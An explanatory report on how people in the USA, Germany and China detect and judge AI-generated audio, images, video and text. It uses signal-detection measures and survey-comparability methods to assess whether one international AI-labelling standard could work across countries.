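# How people in different countries judge AI-generated media, and whether one international labelling standard can fit them

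## What people judge when they judge generated media, and what a label adds

Generated media are audio, images, video and text that an AI system produces wholly or mainly. Cheap tools now turn a short written prompt into a photorealistic picture or a plausible news report, and many people cannot tell the results from human-made work. Governments and technology companies have mostly responded with labels, which are notices to the audience or signals to its software that a machine made the item. The European Union and China require labels by law, and California passed a labelling law in 2024. Media cross borders more easily than laws, so a single international standard looks attractive. Whether one standard could work in the USA, Germany and China depends on how differently people there judge generated media.

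Researchers often study how people judge generated media under the heading of "perception". The word covers four things that need not go together: how well people tell generated items from human-made ones, whether they lean towards answering "generated" or "human-made" whatever the item, whether they believe what an item shows, and whether they approve of AI in the media at all.

### Four judgements of one picture

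In an invented example, a regional news site runs a picture of knee-deep brown water in the hall of a railway station. The caption correctly states that the river flooded the station on Tuesday morning. The site had no photographer there, so an editor made the picture with an image generator.

Whether a reader can tell generated pictures from photographs is her *discrimination*, and one picture cannot reveal it, because she may simply have guessed. Psychologists use a set of items and a method from signal detection theory. They take the share of generated items that a person calls machine-made (the hit rate, H) and the share of human-made items that she wrongly calls machine-made (the false-alarm rate, F). Discrimination is then

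d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A person who guesses has a d′ of 0. The *response tendency* comes from the same two numbers:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A negative c means a leaning towards "machine-made", a positive c a leaning towards "human-made".

Suppose the flood picture is in a set of 40, half of them generated. Anna labels 18 of the 20 generated pictures as machine-made, but also 12 of the 20 photographs. Ben labels only 8 of the generated pictures as machine-made, and 2 of the photographs. Each gets 26 of 40 right and has a d′ of 1.03, but their response tendencies are opposite, at −0.77 for Anna and +0.77 for Ben. Anna will probably flag the flood picture and Ben will probably pass it, though neither is better at telling generated pictures from photographs. A study that showed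 them only generated pictures would score Anna at 90% and Ben at 40%. If the same study compared two countries with these tendencies, a difference in habit would look like a large difference in skill.

At least some AI models lean more strongly than Anna. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared how well people and AI models tell real portraits from generated ones. The human observers hardly leaned at all, recognising 85.7% of the real photographs and 84.7% of the generated ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the generated portraits, which would look superhuman on its own, but it recognised only 31.8% of the real ones because it classified nearly everything as AI-generated.

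The two measures can also change separately in the same people. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a training session in which analysts studied 50 generated images and 7 real ones. The real images had flaws such as compression marks, so that the analysts would not treat every flaw as a sign of AI. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while their c shifted by 0.12 towards "machine-made", a change that could be due to chance.

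*Belief* is a separate judgement. Anna may recognise the flood picture as generated and still correctly believe that the station flooded, perhaps because she heard it on the radio. Ben may take the picture for a photograph but not believe the caption, because he suspects that the site is using a picture of an earlier flood. He is wrong about both the picture and the flood, and the two errors are unrelated.

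In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed Americans a deepfake, a video fabricated with AI, in which a fictional local official admits to taking a bribe. Of 75 people who were first warned that the video was a deepfake, 52 agreed that it was one. More than half of those 52 still judged the man guilty because of what he appeared to confess. In a control group of 100, who saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out by the noise of a slot machine, 12% judged him guilty based on the video. A second American experiment and a British one, with a different video, gave similar shares. Because the official was fictional, some viewers may have been judging a character in a story, and Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule this out. Still, knowing that the video was fake clearly did not settle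 what these viewers thought had happened.

People may also be willing to share a post they recognise as AI-made. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, had about 785 people, most of them from the USA, India and Singapore, rate online posts. On the whole, the surer people were that AI had made a post, the less they believed it or wanted to share it. But among posts that raters judged about 90% likely to be AI-made, the researchers picked out 50 with an average sharing score of 0.65 and another 50 with a score of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. The posts people were more willing to share had matching text and pictures, and more emotional appeal.

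The same study shows how easily a researcher can merge the senses. Its measure of "trustworthiness" is a post's belief score minus its AI-likelihood score. A post scores zero if a reader fully believes it and is sure that AI made it, but also if a reader believes none of it and thinks a human made it. A comparison of countries based on this score could not distinguish these opposite judgements.

The last kind of judgement, *approval*, concerns the practice more than the item. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) asked people in six countries how comfortable they were with different ways of making news. On average, 62% were comfortable with news made entirely by a human journalist and 12% with news made entirely by AI. Only 26% were comfortable with journalists using AI to create a realistic image when no real photograph is available, as the editor of the flood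 story did. The six countries included the USA but not Germany or China.

People's approval of a generated image depends partly on why the publisher used it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which people responded better to a generated news image when the publisher said it protected somebody's privacy than when the stated reason was to save money. Generated images still reduced trust in the organisation somewhat compared with photographs. A reader can therefore identify the flood picture correctly, believe the report and think less of the site for running it. A survey question about "trust in AI-generated news" might measure any of these three judgements.

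### Marks for people and marks for software

Labels can take two forms. A *visible label* is a notice, icon or spoken disclosure that people can perceive, such as the words "AI generated" in the corner of the flood picture. A *machine-readable mark* is a signal that software can read but people normally cannot perceive.

The two main forms of machine-readable mark are metadata, which travels in the file alongside the picture, and watermarks, which are patterns in the pixels that the eye does not notice. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widespread metadata scheme, C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. When somebody creates an image, the tool writes its own name, the author and the editing history into a cryptographically signed record. The signature makes the record hard to forge, but the record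 is lost when somebody takes a screenshot, and platforms that do not support the scheme may strip it out. A watermark is part of the picture, so it can remain when the metadata is lost.

Different organisations may have to apply the two kinds of marking. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) describes a draft European code of practice from March 2026, under which the company that provides the generator builds in both signed metadata and a watermark. The organisation that uses the generator adds the visible disclosure, with one icon for fully generated items and another for human-made items that AI has partly modified. For the flood picture, the software company would mark the file and the news site would show the icon.

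The two routes meet when a platform reads a mark and turns it into a notice. *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (Leibowicz, 2024) describes how this went wrong at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Meta began putting "Made with AI" on photographs that people had created with AI tools. The notice also appeared on photographs whose owners had used AI only for small edits, such as extending a background, and they saw it as a punishment. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info". Leibowicz thinks it likely that Meta was reading C2PA data. If so, the signal was probably correct each time, and the problem began when Meta turned it into the words "Made with AI".

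A machine-readable mark that no platform displays changes none of the four judgements, because nobody notices it. A visible label most directly affects the judgement of how an item was made, because a reader who trusts the label does not need to spot signs of AI generation. Not everyone relies on the label, though. Of the 52 people in Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment who thought the video was a deepfake, 22 gave the warning as a reason and 32 pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect.

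### Process and harm

Labels also differ in purpose. *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, separated two goals that people had tended to treat as one. A *process-based* label, such as "AI-generated", describes how an item was made. A *harm-based* label, such as "Misleading" or "False", warns that an item may deceive; the brief's term for this second goal is "impact-based". A hybrid label does both.

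The goals diverge because an AI-made item can be true and a human-made item false. Four versions of the flood story make this plain:

| | The station flooded on Tuesday | The station did not flood on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-made picture** | Process label | Process label and harm label |
| **Camera photograph** | No label | Harm label, for example on an old photograph with a new date |

The two policies give the same result for only two of the four boxes. A rule that covers every generated picture will apply to the harmless illustration of a real flood but not to the recycled photograph. David Rand, a co-author of the brief, told MIT Sloan that much AI-generated content is not misleading and that "a lot of misleading content is not AI-generated".

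Wittenberg and colleagues offer practical reasons why lawmakers so often choose process labels. A platform may find it easier to estimate how somebody made a picture than to establish whether its message is true, and doing so causes less dispute. Americans are also deeply divided over fact-checkers, so they may accept a neutral statement about production more readily than a verdict. Leibowicz adds the political reason that a process label spares lawmakers from giving platforms even more power to rule on what content means. The drawback is that a process label uses how the content was made as a substitute for what readers want to know.

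It is a meaningful stand-in, at least for pictures and sound. Fisher's philosophical defence of labelling, *Something AI Should Tell You*, starts from the fact that a camera responds mechanically to light. A photograph is therefore evidence of what stood in front of the lens in a way that a drawing is not. Generated pictures look like photographs but lack that connection to events, a combination she calls "realistic fantasy". On this view, a reader who sees the label on the flood picture should stop treating the picture as evidence that the water was knee-deep, but should still give the caption whatever credit the news site deserves.

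Text is the harder case for Fisher, since writing doesn't record the world the way a camera does and people often lie in prose. She answers that language models err differently from people. A reader can ask what a human writer would gain from lying, but a model that invents a citation has no motive to look for, so readers need other checks and have to know when to use them. Her argument depends on readers knowing what those checks are. Fisher admits that few do now, but she expects readers to learn.

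Readers do not separate process from harm as neatly as the definitions do. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested process-based, harm-based and hybrid labels on 7,579 Americans, and every kind lowered belief in the post. All the images tested were misleading, so lower belief was the right response, but the labels might also lower belief in the true flood story.

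### Which countries, and what "one standard" could mean

The USA, Germany and China make a useful comparison because they differ in most of the ways that could matter for a label. Their languages differ, so any wording needs translation. EU labelling law applies in Germany, China has its own national rules, and the USA has no general federal requirement. Their media systems differ too. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) took genuine news texts for a detection test from the public radio network NPR in the USA, the public television news programme Tagesschau in Germany and the state broadcaster CCTV in China.

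That study is the other reason for the choice. In 2022 it tested 3,002 people in the three countries on audio, images and text, using the same design in each. Frank and colleagues picked the countries because good generative models existed for their languages, because they could recruit large enough samples there, and because the cultures are diverse. But with only three countries, which differ in language, media system and law, we can't tell from a difference between Chinese and German answers alone which of these factors is responsible.

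Do people in the USA, Germany and China differ so much in discrimination, response tendency, belief or approval that a labelling standard would have to vary by country to have the same intended effect? The answer depends on which of four things the standard fixes.

| What the standard fixes | Applied to the flood picture | What it would mean to calibrate it |
|---|---|---|
| The mark | Every image generator writes the same kind of signed record and watermark into the file | Almost nothing, since software reads the mark in the same way everywhere |
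| The wording | Readers in all three countries see the same icon or phrase | Finding the words in each language from which readers draw the same conclusion |
| The duty to label | The same parties must label the same kinds of item | Moving the threshold, for example exempting small AI edits in one country only |
| The effect | Readers stop treating the picture as evidence but still believe the true report | Changing the words, size or position of the label in each country until tests show that result |

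Someone can consistently want a worldwide standard for the mark but not for the wording. The duty to label is hard to define even within one jurisdiction. Sekwenz points out that noise reduction, automatic subtitles and colour correction all involve AI without obviously making an item "AI-generated". Where populations respond differently to a label, a regulator can standardise its wording or its effect, but not both. For example, the same phrase might make Americans slightly wary and make Germans dismiss the story altogether.

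An effect standard must also specify which judgement it is meant to change. Anna already calls most pictures machine-made, so she learns little from a label on the flood picture, while Ben learns a good deal. Labelling generated pictures also won't directly fix Anna's distrust of real photographs, which carry no label. If most people in one country were like Anna and most in another were like Ben, a stronger label might be right for the second country and do nothing for the first.

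## How well people in the USA, Germany and China detect generated media

Only one study has given the same kind of detection test to people in the USA, Germany and China. Frank and colleagues ran it in 2022 and presented it in May 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a computer-security conference. Most participants took most items for human-made and could hardly tell the generated ones from the rest. Much better generators have appeared since the survey, so its results are best read as a baseline.

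### The 2022 test

The panel company Kantar recruited about 1,000 adults in each country between June and September 2022. The researchers randomly assigned each person to audio, images or text. People in the audio and text groups judged 30 items each, and people in the image group judged 32. Half the items were generated. Participants knew that machines had made some items, but not how many. They rated each item from −3 ("definitely non-human") to +3 ("definitely human"), with 0 for "unsure".

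To generate the voices, Tacotron 2 turned each sentence into a spectrogram, which maps the frequencies that sound at each moment, and HiFi-GAN turned the spectrogram into a sound wave. Both models were trained separately for each language. The generated images were portraits from StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid had assembled them for an earlier experiment, checking that the faces had no obvious flaws and pairing each one with a similar real photograph. For the text, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 two complete news articles as examples, plus the headline and summary of a third, and had it write the body of the third.

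Participants in all three countries saw the same portraits, but the voices and news texts were in English for Americans, German for Germans and Chinese for Chinese participants. Differences between countries in detecting generated audio or text may therefore come from differences between the items.

Accuracy ranged from 45.9% for Germans judging images to 59.2% for Germans judging audio. The other seven groups scored between 48.6% and 54.5%, and guessing would give 50%. Individual scores varied only a little more than they would from guessing. Guessing on 30 items gives a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the observed standard deviation was between 9 and 12 points in every group except Germans judging audio, where it was 14.

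Frank and colleagues suspect that the generated German voices were worse than the English and Chinese ones, because they sounded more "robotic" and noisier, though they call this anecdotal. The effect of age fits their suspicion, since younger listeners can do better only if the generated voices have audible flaws. In the German audio group, they estimate that accuracy fell from 68.6% among the youngest listeners to 51.0% among the oldest. The next clearest drops, for German images and Chinese text, were only about three points.

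### Discrimination and leaning in the nine groups

Accuracy doesn't show which answer people lean towards, so we need d′ and the response tendency for the nine groups, as in the flood-picture example. Here we calculate both from the "human" answers. If h is the share of human-made items that a group calls human, and g is the share of generated items that it calls human, then d′ = z(h) − z(g), and the response tendency is the mean of z(h) and z(g). As before, a positive tendency means a leaning towards "human-made".

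Germans who judged text called 67.52% of the real articles and 59.27% of the generated articles human. Since z(0.6752) is 0.45 and z(0.5927) is 0.23, their d′ is 0.45 − 0.23 = 0.22, and their response tendency is the average of the two values, 0.34. A person with a d′ of 0.22 and no tendency toward either answer would get about 54% right.

| Group | Human-made items called human | Generated items called human | Accuracy | d′ | Response tendency |
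|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, USA | 73.7% | 72.2% | 50.6% | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Audio, Germany | 76.9% | 58.9% | 59.2% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Audio, China | 58.1% | 54.9% | 51.7% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Images, USA | 74.2% | 77.7% | 48.6% | −0.11 | 0.71 |
| Images, Germany | 70.9% | 78.6% | 45.9% | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Images, China | 61.1% | 61.2% | 49.9% | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Text, USA | 72.7% | 70.3% | 51.5% | 0.07 | 0.57 |
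| Text, Germany | 67.5% | 59.3% | 54.5% | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Text, China | 67.9% | 62.8% | 52.5% | 0.14 | 0.39 |

The percentages and accuracies are from Frank and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from those percentages. The calculation pools everybody's answers and gives no margins of error, so differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful. The percentages are consistent with the accuracies, since averaging h and 1 − g reproduces the published accuracy to within half a point in all nine rows. The paper's average ratings are harder to use because its tables are inconsistent. Americans rated human voices 0.61 points higher than Germans did in one table, but only 0.03 points higher in another.

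Apart from the German results for audio, the countries differ more in how strongly people lean towards one answer (response tendency) than in how well they tell generated media from real media (d′). The largest remaining gap in d′ is 0.24, between Germans and Chinese judging images. The largest gap in response tendency is 0.45, between Americans and Chinese judging audio, and the same two countries differ by 0.43 on images. The countries are fairly close on both measures for text.

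Americans mistook about 78 out of 100 generated portraits for human-made ones, while Chinese participants mistook about 61. But Americans failed to recognise only about 26 out of 100 real portraits, compared with 39 for Chinese participants. These differences nearly cancel out, and American and Chinese accuracy did not differ reliably in any medium. Frank and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their statistical model. When they compared two countries, one was often better at recognising human-made items and the other at recognising generated ones.

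All nine tendencies are positive, so people in all three countries leaned towards calling media human-made, unlike Anna, who calls most pictures machine-made. Americans came closest to Ben, whose tendency was 0.77. If those tendencies still held, a label on a generated portrait would correct more people in the USA than in China.

Americans and Germans had a negative d′ for images, which means that they called generated faces human more often than real ones. People who see no difference between the two score zero, so these groups must have responded to some difference and misinterpreted it. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) summarises earlier research on this effect, which psychologists call AI hyperrealism. Generated faces tend to look more average, familiar and attractive than real ones, and people seem to take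 those qualities as signs of a real person. The Chinese participants judged the same 32 portraits and showed no such reversal, but the faces may not have been equally familiar to all three groups, since only a quarter were East Asian.

Chinese readers were at most slightly better at detecting GPT-3's Chinese articles than Americans were at detecting its English ones, with a d′ of 0.14 against 0.07. Frank and colleagues found this surprising, because English made up 93.69% of the documents that trained GPT-3 and Chinese only 0.16%.

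Careless answering could account for part of the measured leaning toward "human". The researchers discarded people whose completion time fell outside the usual range for their country and medium, and everyone who gave all items the same rating. This cut the sample from 3,002 to 2,609, removing 18% of the American, 12.5% of the German and 9% of the Chinese participants. The time rule should remove about 5% in each country, so roughly one American in eight must have given every item the same rating. Others may have answered "human" to nearly everything and stayed in the sample, which would produce the American pattern of a strong leaning and a d′ near zero. Only ratings of +1 or more counted as "human", so a habit of choosing the midpoint would lower a country's measured tendency to answer "human" even if its participants were not suspicious.

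### Later tests, and why half right is not always chance

No later study appears to have given one detection test to people in all three countries. The closest is the survey in Veriff's *Most Americans can't tell a deepfake from reality* (2026). In February 2026, Kantar asked 1,000 adults in each of the USA, the UK and Brazil to judge eight real and eight generated or manipulated visuals. Americans averaged 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance. Veriff calls this statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but if the scale is linear, 0.07 means about 53.5% correct, and a sample of 1,000 people judging 16 items each should be large enough to detect that difference. Veriff sells identity checks, so it benefits from the conclusion that people cannot spot fakes themselves.

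*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) compares how well experts detect generated text in nine languages, including English and Chinese but not German. The expert annotators identified the source of texts with more than 87.6% accuracy in both English and Chinese. News articles were among the easier kinds of text to identify, and Wikipedia articles were the hardest, probably because language models train on so much of Wikipedia.

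The later evidence for Germany and China otherwise comes from separate studies that used different material. *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) tested 104 German-speaking adults in April 2025 on pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants identified 63.7% of the AI images overall, but only 29% of those from the generator FLUX.1-dev. The study used just five pictures from each generator and recruited participants through professional networks, social media and research newsletters, so its results don't show how well people in Germany as a whole detect AI images.

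*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) studied photographs of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. The 136 online volunteers wrote 98% of their explanations in Chinese, though that does not show where they lived. They judged real photographs alongside images from six generators from late 2025 and got 64.8% right. The Chinese image group in 2022 got 49.9% right, but the images were of a different subject and the sample was of a different kind.

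Volunteers caught 48.5% and 51.0% of the images from the two strongest generators. Tan and colleagues call this chance, but the volunteers also called 35.8% of the *real* photographs synthetic, so people who saw no difference would have caught about 36% of the generated images too. Measured against that rate, d′ for the hardest generator, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, is about 0.33, which is very poor but above chance.

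The same correction changes the result for video. In *DF26* (2026), an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips of people speaking. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of those from current video generators. The paper calls the second figure barely above chance, but the two figures together give a d′ of 0.77. Its supplement does use the right baseline for one generator, LTX 2.3, given the first frame of a real video to animate. People flagged 25.2% of these clips as fake and 24.0% of real ones, so they could not tell the difference.

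### Where people do better than chance

How visible the flaws are depends heavily on the generator. Tan and colleagues' volunteers caught 93.0% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and 83.1% of those from Tencent's Hunyuan-Image-3.0, both current when the study began. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on portraits from five generators released between 2020 and 2025, and found that portraits from newer generators were not necessarily harder to detect. They also inspected 100 pictures from each generator, and the flaws they found may explain why. Over half the faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, had unnaturally smooth skin, and over half of those from StyleGAN3 had strange skin patterns, which appeared in at most a fifth of the faces from its predecessor, StyleGAN2.

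Frank and colleagues used StyleGAN2 portraits from a set already checked for obvious flaws, so their image test was hard, even by later standards. Högemann and colleagues report that people who judged faces from the same collection in Nightingale and Farid's original experiment scored 48.2%, almost the same as Frank and colleagues' American image group.

The method of generation also affects how well people detect AI-generated video, but not in a consistent direction. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people detected 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image but only 43% of those it had made from a text prompt. In *DF26*, the animated clips were harder to detect for two of the three generators that offered both methods. *Synthetic Realities* used film scenes, historical footage and landscapes, while *DF26* used people talking, and a slowly moving face probably gives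 a model fewer chances to make mistakes.

Accuracy also rises after people study a few examples with the answers shown. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), the share of AI images people caught rose from 42.1% before this practice to 55.9% after it, and the share of real images they recognised rose from 77.5% to 81.9%. Both figures rose, so people had become better at telling the images apart, not merely more suspicious. Guo and colleagues trained participants to look for particular flaws, and the 342 who were retested five months later showed no significant loss of accuracy.

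Practice helps much less when people aren't told the right answers. Tan and colleagues' volunteers were no better on their last five pictures than on their first five. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), people judged portraits only slightly better than chance and improved little over repeated sessions.

Having more kinds of evidence also helps. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) compared hearing people with deaf and hard-of-hearing people on deepfake videos with sound. Hearing people got 88.0% right (d′ = 2.35), and deaf and hard-of-hearing people got 76.4% right (d′ = 1.47). In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, a study run from Singapore, Chen and Goh (2026) showed young adults clips of public figures, also with sound. The participants recognised 79% of the real videos and caught 72% of the deepfakes. Combining what they saw and heard with what they knew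 about the speaker seemed to help them recognise the real videos.

A voice alone gives people fewer clues. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners identified AI-generated voices as such only about 60% of the time, and took a clone and the original for the same speaker about 80% of the time. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people did significantly better than chance on both faces and voices. But as the title implies, being good at one does not make a person good at the other. Results for portraits in one country are therefore a poor guide to how well its people would detect AI-generated voices.

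The highest score on still images comes from a test that combined several of these advantages. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 played an online browser game, offered in Korean and English, and told real portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 versions with 85.2% accuracy. Every player had first judged four practice portraits and learned the answers. The players had also chosen to take part, mostly because somebody had shared the game with them, and received a humorous title for their score at the end. On phones, players who said they looked at skin and surface texture scored about four points higher than comparable players who did not.

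*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* reports that 19 AI models scored between 58.3% and 92.8% on the same portraits, so the test was not trivially easy. The paper also suggests that people are learning to recognise generated media as they see more of it, but a single test cannot show whether that is true.

In the game, accuracy was 88.5% among players in their twenties and 65.9% among those in their sixties, and it fell more steeply with age on phones than on computers. Frank and colleagues found a similar decline only for German audio, the only group with obvious flaws to detect. They concluded that age and education matter while generated media still have noticeable flaws, but not when everyone is guessing. Age differences between samples can therefore create a difference between countries in one medium but not in another.

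For text, experience seems to matter most. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study in which five people who used language models every day made one error between them on 300 English articles. It also cites a Japanese web survey whose participants recognised human-written text only 31.5% of the time. They had a strong tendency to judge text as machine-made, unlike anyone in the 2022 survey.

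The two surveys that tried to represent whole populations, by Frank and colleagues and by Veriff, both used paid Kantar panels and found that people performed close to chance. People who volunteered out of interest usually did better. Some of that gap is presumably due to skill, because volunteers tend to be younger and more familiar with AI, and some may be due to effort. Frank and colleagues found that their statistical models predicted accuracy better when they included the time a person spent on each item. Panel members who have to judge 30 items and fill in several questionnaires have little reason to listen to a voice twice. Neither kind of study shows how well ordinary people would do if they tried hard.

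### Whether the leaning lasts

Frank and colleagues found the clearest difference between countries in people's leaning towards answering "real" or "generated". The studies below can be used to check whether people still lean as they did in 2022, because they report the shares of real and generated items that people judged correctly, which is enough to calculate leaning in the same way.

| Study | Material | Human-made items recognised | Generated items caught | d′ | Response tendency |
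|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Portraits | 85.7% | 84.7% | 2.09 | 0.02 |
| Chen and Goh | Videos of public figures | 79% | 72% | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Everyday scenes | 80.1% | 58.3% | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Special scenes | 79.4% | 39.6% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| *DF26* | Silent clips, current generators | 76.0% | 52.6% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
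| *DF26* | Silent clips, older deepfakes (CelebDF++) | 75.5% | 74.5% | 1.35 | 0.02 |
| Tan and colleagues | Photographs of evidence | 64.2% | 65.4% | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Greyscale faces without hair | 64.7% | 64.9% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| *Synthetic Realities* | Video clips | 64% | 57% | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Five of the nine tendencies are below 0.1, and only one is close to the American figures from 2022. This does not prove that people have become more suspicious, because these studies used a simple choice between "real" and "AI" instead of a seven-point scale, and hardly any used a representative sample. Still, the 2022 gap between American and Chinese participants may have changed in size or disappeared.

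The two *DF26* rows come from the same people, who judged the current clips and the older deepfakes mixed together in one session. They recognised the real videos equally well in both sets, but their response tendency was 0.02 for the older set and 0.32 for the current one. It was higher for the current set because they mistook more of the fakes for real, not because they had become more trusting. Response tendency therefore depends partly on the material, and can be compared safely between countries only when everyone judges the same items.

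The subject of a picture can affect people's judgements as much as their country does. Tan and colleagues' volunteers judged 51.3% of the real receipts to be generated, often because they mistook creases or a warped edge for an AI error, but they missed only 29.1% of the generated ones. For photographs of damaged electronics, they judged 31.2% of the real pictures to be generated and missed 43.1% of the generated ones. These rates give a tendency of −0.29 for receipts and 0.16 for electronics, a difference of 0.45, which is as large as the one between American and Chinese listeners in 2022.

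Frank and colleagues used different audio and text items in each country, so the differences in leaning for those media may come from the recordings and articles. Some of the Chinese voices may have sounded unnatural, for example, and American listeners might have leaned less towards "human" if they had heard similar voices. The gap for portraits is harder to explain this way, because everybody saw the same 32 faces and d′ was close to zero in both the USA and China. It is the best evidence that people in the two countries answered differently, although one test with 32 faces cannot show whether they would also differ on pictures of floods or receipts.

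## Whether survey answers can be compared across countries

The gap between American and Chinese ratings of the same portraits reflects how the two populations see them only if participants from both countries who see a face the same way also give it the same rating. Survey researchers call this *measurement invariance*. It matters even more for questions about trust, media literacy or approval of AI, where researchers have no correct answer to check the ratings against.

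### What has to be equal

Researchers cannot observe a person's trust in others directly, so they ask several questions and infer the trust from the answers. The usual model for the answer to one question is

x = τ + λξ + ε.

Here x is the answer, such as 4 on a five-point scale, and ξ is the quality the researcher wants to measure. The loading λ is how many points the answer rises when ξ rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the average answer of people whose ξ is zero, and ε is error.

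Suppose that Americans and Chinese people trust others equally, and a survey asks whether most people are trustworthy. If τ is 3.4 in the USA and 3.8 in China, perhaps because the Chinese wording sounds milder, the Chinese average will be 0.4 points higher. The gap measured in 2022 was about that size, with Chinese participants averaging 3.81 and Americans 3.44 on a five-point scale of generalised trust, the belief that most people can be trusted. Frank and colleagues report no test of invariance, so we don't know how much of that gap reflects a difference in trust.

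If the loading λ is 0.8 in the USA and 0.4 in China, anything that raises trust by the same amount in both countries will seem to have half the effect in China.

*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes three main levels of invariance, each of which adds a condition to those of the level before.

| Level | What must hold in every country | What researchers may then compare |
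|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions reflect the same underlying quality | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings λ are also equal | Relationships, such as how steeply trust rises with age |
| Scalar | The intercepts τ are also equal | Relationships and country averages |

To find out which level a questionnaire reaches, researchers fit the model to all countries at once. They first let every loading (λ) and intercept (τ) vary by country, then force the loadings to be equal, and finally the intercepts too. Each restriction usually makes the model fit the answers a little worse. Researchers commonly accept a restriction if the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, falls by no more than about 0.01. This cut-off is a convention, and *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) allowed a fall of 0.02 for the loadings and 0.01 for the intercepts.

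When researchers use a questionnaire in many countries, its questions rarely all have equal loadings and intercepts across those countries. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a weaker standard, partial invariance, under which two such equal questions are enough to compare averages. Results from simulation studies conflict on whether two are enough.

Recent questionnaires about AI and media have had mixed results on comparability. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measured support for military AI in nine countries. When the researchers treated that support as a single attitude, requiring equal intercepts across countries lowered the fit index by 0.015, which is too much. When they split it into two attitudes, the index fell by 0.009, just inside the limit. Whether the nine averages were comparable therefore depended on a modelling choice, and the researchers mostly analysed relationships within countries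 instead. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) had a clearer success with a media literacy questionnaire, which reached scalar invariance between the USA and Singapore, but that result does not cover Germany or mainland China. *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested a Chinese translation of an AI attitude scale on 920 students, comparing men with women and one academic discipline with another. Passing that test would not justify comparing Chinese students with German ones.

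Some researchers think the worry is exaggerated. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that failed tests are largely a product of arithmetic. If nearly everybody in one country answers 5 out of 5, the answers there barely vary, so answers to different questions correlate differently than in a country where answers spread out. On this view, a failed test does not show that people understand the questions differently. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. Welzel and colleagues would check a questionnaire by seeing whether its scores relate to other variables as theory predicts, but Meuleman and colleagues point out that this check already assumes the scores are comparable.

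Even if Welzel and colleagues are right, their defence mainly covers relationships between variables. Claims that people in one country trust more, or lean more towards "human-made", are comparisons of averages, and a shifted intercept distorts an average whether the shift has a cultural or an arithmetical cause.

### The midpoint and the ends of the scale

A *response style*, a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way whatever the question, can shift averages. Some people prefer the midpoint, some prefer the ends, and others tend to agree with any statement. *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) illustrates the effect with two imaginary countries whose people feel equally loved. On a nine-point scale, the average answer is 6 in one country and 8 in the other, because people in the second use the extreme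 numbers more freely.

Ulitzsch and colleagues also reanalysed a real study of 45 countries, which had found that reported experiences of love rose with economic development up to a point and then fell. After they adjusted for differences in the use of extreme answers, the curvature roughly halved (from −0.29 to −0.14 in standardised units) and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

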